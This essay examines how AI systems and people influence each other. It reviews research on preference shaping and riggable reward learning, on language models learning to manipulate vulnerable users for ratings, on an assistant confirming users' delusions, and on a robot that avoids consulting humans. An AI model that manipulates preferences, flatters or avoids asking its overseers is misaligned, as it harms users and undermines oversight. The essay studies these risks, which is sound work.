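All these tasks are much simpler than giving advice, and the evidence from conversations is mixed. As *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) recounts, Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots with hidden goals could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without being told which tactics to use. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that advice had no effect on a decision involving real money. Some of its 572 participants decided how to split a possible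 £97 prize between themselves and a charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. Ordinary advice may be weaker than advice with a hidden goal. A conversation can also change what people believe without changing what they do, which is why *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately.

### A machine whose every move depends on the person's

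The experiment in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) comes closer to the counting game. Each person moved a mouse or touched a screen to keep a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on her position and on a hidden number chosen by a machine. The machine's goal neither matched hers nor directly opposed it.

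In one version, the machine always set its number to a fixed multiple of the person's position. It tried two slightly different multiples, compared the results against its own goal, and adjusted the multiple accordingly. After repeated adjustments, the game settled close to the machine's best possible result. The 20 people in this version were still responding as well as they could to what they saw on the screen.

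A made-up example shows how a stronger party can settle the outcome through its rule for replying. Suppose a person picks a number h, the machine replies with a number m, and her penalty is (h − 1)² + m². If the machine always replies with zero, her best choice is 1. If it always replies with three times her number, the penalty becomes (h − 1)² + 9h², and her best choice is 0.1. A machine that wanted her to pick a number near zero could therefore use the second rule, without ever telling her what to pick.

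The counting-game master leaves the novice's moves alone and cancels their effect, while this machine changes which move is best for her. Its number is always a multiple of hers, so it depends on her completely, and it steers her through that dependence.

Responding to people doesn't always work against them. In another version of the experiment, with the same goals on both sides, the machine kept adjusting its number to suit its own goal. The faster it adjusted, the better the result was for the person, who in effect led while the machine followed. Chasnov and colleagues note that the machine's side could alone choose between these outcomes by changing how the machine learns. A person who worked out what the machine was doing might recover some of what they had lost, but the machine could then reason one level higher, much as Lewis and Richardson's predictor could always use a faster computer.

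Two of the same researchers later designed a machine to find the result that is best for the person. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a game in which a person tries to keep a circle small. The machine is designed to pursue the same goal but isn't given the rule that determines the circle's size, so it varies how it replies and measures how she reacts. In tests with 80 people on the simplest version and 20 on each of three harder ones, the machine consistently approached the best result for the person. It needed her reactions to do this, and the result depended on her aim. But the experimenters had chosen that aim for her, as Isa and colleagues acknowledge, so the tests don't show how well the method would find what a person really wants.

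### Is an arranged choice still a contribution?

The people who interacted with each of these machines already had habits and goals. Philosophers have asked what would follow if someone had arranged those habits and goals too. They mainly wanted to know whether a person could then be free and deserve blame, but their examples also help us think about mutual influence.

Alfred Mele gave an extreme case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). It takes place in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She works out that if she puts together a particular zygote in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She creates the zygote and never interferes again. Ernie grows up thoughtful and self-controlled, and thirty years later he considers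 his options carefully and does what Diana planned. Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie is no different from anyone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible for anything.

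Mele doesn't claim that the argument succeeds. Derk Pereboom does endorse a similar one, which he published in 2001 and later revised. He describes four versions of a man called Plum, who kills someone called White for selfish reasons:

- In Case 1, neuroscientists make Plum's reasoning more selfish by pressing a button just before he decides.
- In Case 2, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
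- In Case 3, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In Case 4, nobody manipulated him, but he lives in a deterministic universe and ordinary causes gave him the same character.

In every case Plum acts on his own desires, nobody compels him, and he would have acted differently given strong enough reasons. Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, usually give these as the conditions for responsibility. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He sees no difference between one case and the next that would make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

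Michael McKenna replied in 2008 by taking the cases in reverse order. Case 4 describes an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, and it isn't obvious that such a person is never responsible. If there is no important difference between the cases, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1 either. McKenna accepts that this sounds odd, but he thinks it seems less odd once we remember how much like an ordinary person Plum is supposed to be. Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases instead.

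Diana's design of Ernie makes a clear difference to mutual influence. Suppose Diana wants a letter, and thirty years later Ernie writes it to her. She would not have received it without him, but she knew every word before he was born, because she designed him to write it. Now suppose an ordinary man in the same deterministic universe writes the same letter to his sister. She didn't design him, so she can learn something from the letter, and the two can influence each other even though their every act has a cause. The second step of Mele's argument may be right about responsibility, but it fails for mutuality, which depends on whether what one party receives came from that same party.

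This also limits what the compatibilist reply can achieve, because a person can be fully responsible for a choice that gives the stronger party nothing it hadn't put there. If McKenna is right, Ernie may have written the letter freely, out of a wish of his own, and can take the credit or blame for it. But he has told Diana nothing new, because she decided what the letter would say.

The same test separates Pereboom's cases. In Case 1, the neuroscientists who ask Plum for his opinion hear reasoning they strengthened a moment ago. In Case 2, they hear the results of their programming mixed with the effects of everything that has happened to him since. If they couldn't foresee those years, he may have a great deal to tell them. In Case 4, they had no part in shaping him. Pereboom may be right that the cases are alike in blame, but Plum has more influence on the neuroscientists the more there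 is about him that they neither caused nor foresaw.

Molina's God falls between Diana and an ordinary adviser. Diana's design determines what Ernie will do, while Molina's God creates people without deciding what they would choose, so arguments that start from determinism don't apply directly to Molina's theory. But both Diana and Molina's God know the result before creating anyone, and neither would have created a person whose choices would spoil the plan.

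An adviser that meets its client when she is forty can arrange her choices, but it has to work with a character formed by other people and events. What she tells it in the first week comes from a life it had no part in. If it advises her for another forty years, more and more of what she tells it will result from what it has told her.

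## When an AI shapes the preferences it responds to

A long-serving adviser both responds to a client's preferences and shapes them, and AI researchers worry that AI systems could do this faster. Developers often train these systems to satisfy people's preferences, and measure success by clicks, purchases or ratings. But a system's behaviour can change those preferences, and people then judge its later behaviour by the new ones. The system can therefore score well either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

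Suppose a music app has thousands of good pop songs but only twenty good jazz recordings. A listener who loves jazz soon runs out of it and starts giving low ratings. If the app plays her enough pop that she comes to like it, her ratings rise and stay high. An app trained to get high ratings can learn to do this without anyone at the company planning it. Changing what a person wants is called preference shaping, even when the change is unintended.

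The chess master beat the novice without changing the novice's goal, but a system that shapes preferences could get her to enjoy losing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this loop mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually describe an AI system's task with a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system might do. In this model, the reward function can change. The person is in a "cognitive state", θ, at each step, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions affect both the outside world and the person's next cognitive state.

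In this model, the same action can have several scores, because a person might hate something today and love it after a month of exposure. If no way for the AI to behave is best by all the reward functions she could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions to use in judging the AI's behavior.

Their main example is a man called Bob. Each day, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The scores are as follows:

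| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the designers count whatever Bob thinks at the time of each action. Recommender systems that learn from clicks do roughly this, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. On the first day Bob still dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing them scores −100. After that he likes them, and every further day scores +100. Over H days, the totals are:

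- showing them every day: −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200
- never showing them: 10H

| Number of days | Never showing them | Showing them every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 365 | 3,650 | 36,300 |

Over three days or more, the system does better by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his objection counts only on the first day. After that, Bob judges the system by the preferences it has given him.

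Bob could try to protect himself by objecting more strongly. To outweigh a year of conspiracy theories, his score for the first day would have to be below −32,750, more than 300 times as strong as his original objection. Carroll and colleagues considered the suggestion that someone who really minded would report a number like that, and replied that Bob the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate his scores too, so the two Bobs would keep exaggerating to outdo each other.

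Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for permanent changes in a person. If the system can get a higher average score in the long run from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period it scores more by changing her, however many points it loses at first. If a change lost the system 1,000 points and then gained it one point a day, it would make up the loss in under three years.

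The numbers in Bob's case are invented, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is. Bob still has a strange sort of influence, because what he would come to like limits what the system does. If he would have hated conspiracy theories even after becoming a conspiracy theorist, the system would have left him alone. Molina similarly thought that facts about what people would choose limit what God can do. But over any period longer than two days, the wish Bob started with doesn't affect what he ends up watching.

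One possible fix is to optimize the system only for today's score. This would protect Bob but make other problems worse. Clickbait headlines, for example, get more clicks at first but later leave readers disillusioned, so only a system optimized for longer-term results has an incentive to avoid them. YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly for this reason.

### Judging by the wishes people started with

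A more promising fix is to judge everything by the preferences people had at the start. Bob hated conspiracy theories at first, so a system that followed his original preferences would never show him any. It would gain nothing by changing his mind, because his later opinions wouldn't count.

However, the result depends on when the designers asked him. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he later lost interest for his own reasons, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months might not help, because once he is a conspiracy theorist again, he will say he wants to stay one.

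An AI that follows a person's initial wishes can also lead him to give them up. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant that follows this wish encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because it acts only on his original wish.

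Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and found a problem with each:

| Name | What the system tries to satisfy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at the time of each action | It pays to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even over a single day |
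| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | It can lock them in, or push her away from them, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have had at each point without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and it still turns Derek into a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current preferences, as long as they develop just as they would have without the system | Often the system can do nothing at all |
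| Myopic reward | Her current preferences, looking one step ahead | It still favours clickbait, and it makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Only what all her possible selves rate at least as highly as inaction, with ties going to options that no other beats for every self | Often only inaction qualifies |

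These answers either allow influence that people would object to or prevent the system from doing much. Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula of this kind could be right in every case. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but exercise gives her energy, and then she is glad of them and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Most people would be alarmed by what happens to Bob and fairly relaxed about Diana, so a formula that uses only the scores must get at least one of the two cases wrong.

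Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably well without a theory of changing preferences. A friend who drags Diana out for a run, for example, has no such theory. But the friend can easily misjudge her, and Diana may drag the friend out next week. An AI that models Diana far better than she models it is unlikely to misjudge her, and she is unlikely to influence it in return.

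### Learning what people want without choosing the answer

Another approach is to design the learning process so that the system can discover people's wishes but cannot affect what it discovers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out exactly what this would require.

They imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor. She asks one of her parents which she should be, and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so she expects 10 points if her goal turns out to be banking and 1 point if it turns out to be medicine. Whether she is really learning anything depends on what she already believes about her parents:

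| What the child believes | What happens when she chooses whom to ask | Name for the process |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, but she doesn't know on which career | Either parent gives the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Each career has a 50% chance whichever parent she asks, but the two might answer differently | Unriggable but influenceable |
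| Her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor | She chooses her career by choosing a parent | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. For every possible goal, and every history of what the learner has done and seen, the following must hold:

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

The sum covers every possible world. The learner's actions can affect how much it finds out about the world, but the probability of each goal in each possible world is already fixed.

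Unriggability is a weaker condition, requiring only that the average of the goals the learner expects to end up with is the same whatever it plans to do. This stops the learner from pushing the odds in its favour, but not from manipulating its goals in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, and scores a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to score when the other side wins instead. The chance that it will score for a white win is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

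Riggable learners can behave still more oddly. Suppose the child loses one point for asking her mother, whichever career she ends up with. She will still ask her mother, because she would then get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with one point if she asked her father. Yet by the standards of either career, she would have done better to ask her father.

In one simulation, a robot knew that both parents would say "doctor", but under its rules, banker and doctor counted as equally likely to be right until it asked. It therefore valued going straight for the banker's money at 4.9 points, which is half of 10, minus a small penalty for moving. If it asked first, it could get at most 0.7, so it never asked. This is troubling for anyone who hopes that a superior intelligence would keep consulting people, because the better it can predict an unwelcome answer, the more reason it has to avoid the question.

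Armstrong and colleagues found that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened without the learner. In their example, a system has to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write its own. If it instead has to pursue the goal that people would have put there had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own message.

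This protection has drawbacks. An adviser built this way would serve the wishes its client would have had if she had never met it. If a year of honest advice had shown her that she misunderstood her pension, the adviser would still disregard her better-informed wishes. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify the learning process while the system is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to settle many details in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as "a parent".

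With an uninfluenceable process, facts about people would determine the system's goal, and the system could not change those facts. Influence over the goal would run only from people to the system, which favours the weaker party. But people would have to give up most of their chances to revise the goal later, because any opportunity for them to change it is also an opportunity for the system to influence them.

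### Evidence from simulated users and real conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users into rating them highly. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Testing such a model on ten ordinary users would probably have revealed nothing wrong. But the users were simulated and the models are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products that people use.

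In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The conversations came from a single week in December 2025, and the researchers used AI models to sort and summarise them to protect privacy. They looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really the user's, and actions that went against the user's values. Their idea of having one's own values draws partly on Carl Rogers, who thought that therapy should restore people's ability to sense their own values and act on them.

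Serious problems were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About one in 2,000 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,500 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user taking on a value judgement that wasn't their own. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

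In most of the belief problems, unlike in Bob's example, users brought the idea themselves, such as a suspicion that someone was following them. Claude confirmed it emphatically, the user built on the answer, and Claude confirmed that too. Each influenced the other at every step, but Claude mainly made the user more confident in what they already thought. A person in this loop has plenty of effect on the AI system, but there is no one in the loop who might disagree with them.

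Conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm also received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, and used the model's scores to choose among up to 32 replies to each. The share of harmful answers changed little, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly rewarded the behaviour nor discouraged it.

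The study covers only one product. It looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted an action later and never came back to say so. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to Claude changed what people believed. A man who tells Claude that his neighbours are spying on him may have been just as sure of it the day before.

A randomised trial can deal with that last problem, because chance decides who gets which kind of AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and assigned people to versions at random. The psychological effects depended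 on both how strongly the model sought a relationship and how long people were exposed to it. However, someone might rely on an adviser for years, which is much longer than the trial lasted.

### How persuasive AI systems have become

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far AI systems can move people when they are trying to. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change with what happened after a chat about something neutral. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, which was more than any group of humans managed:

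| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Of the people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

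The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speeds and lengths, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This counts against the idea that today's systems win by understanding people better. A superior intelligence that did understand people far better might not need so many words.

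Attitudes were measured right after the conversation, so the scores don't show whether the changes lasted. An attitude to a policy is also easier to change than a preference someone has held for years. But the AI systems influenced behavior as well as opinions. In the last experiment, they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, advice from ChatGPT made no difference to how people divided a possible prize with a charity. Only the fundraising systems were meant to get donations, which may explain much of the difference in results.

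Persuading people with true information doesn't by itself make their new preferences any less their own. But twelve true facts about a housing policy may all favour the same side, so the adviser that slanted its reports towards plan A could have done it using only true statements.

### Parents shape people too

Shaping someone's preferences doesn't by itself make a relationship one-sided. Parents choose a child's language, food, religion and bedtime stories, and by the age of ten she wants many things because they wanted her to. If being shaped by others cancelled a person's influence, no child could influence her parents, and nobody could influence anyone, because everyone is shaped by other people.

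This objection is correct, and researchers who study harmful influence accept much of it. Sharma and colleagues say that children are right to defer to their parents, and that deferring to someone does harm only if it leaves a person with false beliefs, values that aren't hers, or actions that don't fit her values. Diana's trainer changes her preferences just as surely as Bob's system changes his.

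However, as with Ernie's letter to the goddess who designed him, it matters whether the listener shaped the preference. A preference can be a person's own in relation to one listener but not another. A woman whose parents brought her up to hate debt tells her AI financial adviser something new when she says she wants to pay off her mortgage early. If the adviser had spent a year teaching her to hate debt, it would be hearing its own opinion, even if she meant it sincerely.

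The remaining case, a child influencing the parents who shaped her, is harder. She can do it largely because parents aren't very good at shaping children. A child whose parents want her to be a doctor may become a drummer. They can't foresee what she will make of their advice, and she also learns from teachers, friends and books. By fifteen, she is telling them things they didn't teach her and didn't expect to hear.

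A vastly superior intelligence might make far fewer mistakes and have fewer competitors. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If a girl's friends and teachers all consult the same system she does, some of what she hears from them will have come from it too, giving it a reach that parents have never had.

### Endorsement and awareness

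If it is sometimes acceptable for an AI to shape a person's preferences, there should be some way to tell when. The most natural test is to ask the person whether she still endorses the preference once she knows how she got it.

Carroll and colleagues use an example to show the problem with relying on a person's later approval. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than nagging her. It stops encouraging her to eat well, and she eventually eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. She approves of what happened, though she would have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

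The conversations with Claude support the same conclusion. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief went on believing it, while users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them often regretted it immediately. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". When someone disowns a preference, that is good evidence that something went wrong, but endorsement is much weaker evidence that nothing did. A superior intelligence could also predict which new preferences a person would endorse and instil only those.

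Requiring both the earlier and the later self to approve would protect Alice, but it would also stop Diana's trainer from getting her to exercise. Similarly, few people would have learned the piano if they could have vetoed practice at age eight.

Another idea is that shaping someone's preferences is wrong when they don't notice it happening. Jon Elster developed this idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable about a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that, like the fox's, shrink to fit what is available without the person being aware of it. He contrasted this process with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less.

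Adaptive preferences let a stronger party change people without arguing with them. Suppose an adviser wants its client to stop choosing plan A. It could make plan A require seven forms and a three-week wait, and let her gradually decide that she never liked it much. The adviser could then honestly say that it always does what she asks. Nobody would have lied to her, and she would probably see the change as a sign that she had matured.

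Not all adaptive preferences are suspect, though. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess has adapted to what he can do, and it would be insulting to tell him that his love of chess isn't his own. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that such preferences can be rational if the person endorses them, which raises the problem with Alice again.

Awareness of an influence is also a poor test by itself. People don't usually notice how they came to love their mother's cooking, but they still genuinely love it. On the other hand, some of Claude's users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, and it directed them even though they knew they were letting it do so.

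### Who gains, and who can change their mind

The adviser who earned a commission on plan A seems worse than one who simply preferred it, which suggests looking at what the shaper gains. Steven Lukes made interests central to his account of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Political scientists had mostly studied power by asking who won open disputes or who decided which issues came up at all. Lukes thought the most effective use of power was to shape people's wants so that no dispute arose.

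One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution. East Chicago, Indiana, passed rules against it in 1949, but the neighbouring steel town of Gary waited until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary's main employer, U.S. Steel, had such a reputation for power that it barely had to say anything. Someone who studied only the arguments in Gary would have found little sign of the company's influence.

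Lukes's theory explains why a person who always gets what she asks for may still have little power. But Lukes held that power over others works against their interests, so he needed a way to identify people's interests apart from what they want, and critics asked who was supposed to decide what those interests were.

The shaper's gain is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show on its own whether the influence is bad. The system that changed Bob earned no commission and gained only his approval, while a piano teacher makes a living from her pupils' love of music, and most people see nothing sinister in that. A better test, suggested by Armstrong and colleagues' idea of rigging, is whether the shaper would have pushed the other way if the other preference had been easier to satisfy. The music app would have taught its listener to love jazz if it had held thousands of jazz recordings and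 twenty pop songs. A good piano teacher wouldn't switch to teaching the recorder just because recorder pupils are easier to please.

The last proposal asks whether the person can later reject the influence. Children can grow up and reject what their parents taught them, and many do, but under reward lock-in the system reverses any change of heart Bob has. This test is the most relevant to mutual influence, because someone who can still change her mind can still tell the stronger party something it didn't put in her mind.

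But it is hard to check whether she really can. Lukes suggested watching what people do when the power over them weakens, and pointed to members of India's lower castes who tried to rise within the caste system or leave it when they had the chance. A client could similarly stop using her adviser for six months and see whether she still wanted plan B. If the wish faded, the adviser may have been sustaining it. But Diana's wish to exercise might fade too, and that would hardly show that it was a bad one. A wish that lasts is also hard to interpret. Elster thought that preferences people acquire by learning tend to last, whereas the fox might want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch. But people can also go on believing a conspiracy theory after the website where they found it has shut down.

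A stronger party could pass all of these tests and still decide what someone ends up wanting. Suppose an AI adviser knows twenty true and relevant facts about a client's savings, but the client only has time to hear five. Of the 15,504 possible selections, some would lead her to want plan A and others plan B, and the adviser can foresee which. It might gain nothing either way, tell her openly that it is choosing, and leave her free to change her mind, and she might endorse the result. But it can't avoid affecting what she wants, because any five facts will have some effect, and so will saying nothing.

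A human adviser also selects what to tell someone, but doesn't know where each selection will lead, so the outcome isn't really the adviser's doing. An AI that does know could give some of the choice back to the person by answering only the questions she asks. It might be able to predict her questions, but they would still come from her unless it had also shaped her curiosity.

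## How being predicted can give the weaker party influence

The ability to predict what people will do can help a stronger party, but it can also give those people influence over it. The stronger party may act on its forecast before they have said or done anything. If it adjusts its conduct to what it expects of them, then what they are disposed to do affects how it acts, and people who know this can sometimes use it.

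### Anticipated reactions

Suppose a minister drops a plan to tax bicycles because she expects parliament to reject it. Parliament has prevented the tax without voting on the plan or even hearing of it. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

The better someone is at foreseeing how others will react, the fewer of those reactions anyone will see. A minister who judged parliament perfectly would introduce only bills it would pass. She would never lose a vote, and a historian who counted votes might conclude that parliament always did what she wanted. U.S. Steel's influence in Gary was similarly hard to see because the company barely had to say anything.

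The political theorist Brian Barry objected that people can get what they want without having any power, because they may happen to benefit from what someone else is doing. Keith Dowding made a similar point about people whose place in society regularly brings them benefits they did nothing to obtain. He called this "systematic luck".

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, replies that some people are so powerful that they don't need to act. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims well. When a police officer starts building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling him about the threat. The godfather gave no order, but it would be odd to say he was merely lucky.

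Abizadeh separates power from luck by asking whether the outcome would have changed if the person had wanted something else. The henchmen would have spared the officer if they had thought the godfather wanted him alive, so the godfather has power. Someone with a reliable supply of clean water gets what she wants every day, but the pipes would still bring her water if she came to prefer kombucha, so she benefits from the water system without having power over it.

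By this test, being predicted can give a person power. If an adviser works out which plan its client wants and carries out that plan before she speaks, her preference affects what the adviser does even though she has done nothing.

### Power without causing anything

Abizadeh goes further and argues that a person can have power over an outcome without playing any part in causing it. A farmer has a machine that can make it rain on dry days, and she intends to use it today if it doesn't rain. It rains, so she doesn't use the machine. She did not cause the rain, but she had made sure that it would rain. A client who would overrule her adviser if it chose the wrong plan, but never needs to, is in a similar position.

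Another of Abizadeh's cases is less convincing. A small-business owner wants low taxes but can't move away because of his family. Hundreds of other owners can move, and the government keeps taxes low so they will stay. The owner who can't move plays no part in the government's decision. Abizadeh still credits him with power because his preferences tend to change with the other owners'. If they all came to need better-educated workers, they would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes.

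But if this owner alone came to want higher taxes, nothing would happen. He gets what he wants only as long as similar people want it too. Similarly, a system can predict someone either by studying her or by studying people like her. An app that recommends jazz to a woman because women of her age in her town like jazz will seem responsive to her until her taste changes and theirs doesn't. She has some influence on it as one member of a large group, but hardly any as an individual.

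### Playing Chicken with a perfect predictor

A person who knows that a stronger party will adjust to her can sometimes do better than she would against an ordinary opponent. The political scientist Steven Brams showed this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must either swerve or drive on. Each driver ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the table below, the person's ranking comes first:

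| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Person swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Person drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Between ordinary drivers, the compromise in which both swerve is unstable. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (2001) explains that either driver could do better by driving on while the other swerves. But if both drive on, they crash.

Suppose that the opponent can foresee the person's choice, and that she knows this. If she decides to drive on, the opponent will foresee it and be left with two options: swerving, which it ranks 2, and crashing, which it ranks 1. It swerves, and she gets her best outcome. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), Brams called this the paradox of omniscience, because the opponent does worse by knowing more.

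Bluffing would not work against a perfect predictor. A driver may be able to frighten an ordinary opponent by looking reckless while secretly planning to swerve, but the predictor would foresee the swerve and drive on. It gives way only to someone who really will drive on. Such a driver doesn't need to convince it, whereas with an ordinary opponent she might have to throw her steering wheel out of the window to show that she can't turn.

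The paradox is fairly rare. Brams considered all 78 games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties. Only six, including Chicken, let the person use the other player's foresight to get her best outcome while the other player gets less than its best. In two more, she can secure her second-best outcome while the other player gets less than its second-best. Both players would prefer another outcome in those two games, but they can't reach it if one is omniscient and the other knows this.

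### Changing course after the first choice

Brams thought that different rules could remove the omniscient player's disadvantage. Under his "theory of moves", the players' first choices only determine where the game starts. They can then take turns changing their choices, each thinking ahead about how the other will respond.

Suppose both drivers have swerved, and the opponent considers driving on after all. It can reason as follows:

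1. If it drives on, it will have its best outcome, and the person will have her second-worst.
2. She will then drive on too, which puts both of them on course for a crash.
3. The opponent will prefer to swerve, which gives her 4 and leaves it with 2.
4. She will stop there, because she has her best outcome.

The opponent would therefore exchange a 3 for a 2, so it stays where it is. The person can reason the same way, so the compromise becomes stable.

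These rules also weaken the person's threat. If she drives on and the opponent swerves, the opponent can turn back towards her, and she must then choose between swerving and crashing. If she foresees this, she does better to swerve first and accept the compromise.

This approach makes sense for a long dispute between two countries, in which each can raise or lower the pressure many times. It is less helpful when one choice settles the matter. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that Brams's solution fails for "normal" games, presumably the standard kind in which each player chooses once. Jordan adds that divine qualities other than omniscience can also put a player at a disadvantage. Kindness might be one, since a driver who is known to care about the other driver's life has an extra reason to swerve.

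Brams's rules also tend to favour the stronger or quicker player. Changing course helps a player most when it can do so faster than its opponent, and a superior intelligence probably could.

### Asking for nine out of ten

Researchers in decision theory have found the same problem in a game about money. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

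The machine can simulate the human completely. The human knows this and writes 9, expecting the machine to foresee the 9 and write 1. The machine does so, because writing 1 earns it a dollar and writing anything higher earns it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that a better predictor should end up with less money.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it always expects her to write either 9 or 5, and responds with 1 or 5. If she writes 5, she gets $5 whichever it expects. If she writes 9, she gets $9 when it foresees her choice and nothing when it doesn't. With a predictor that is right with probability p, writing 9 is therefore better on average when:

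9p > 5, so p > 5/9, or about 56%

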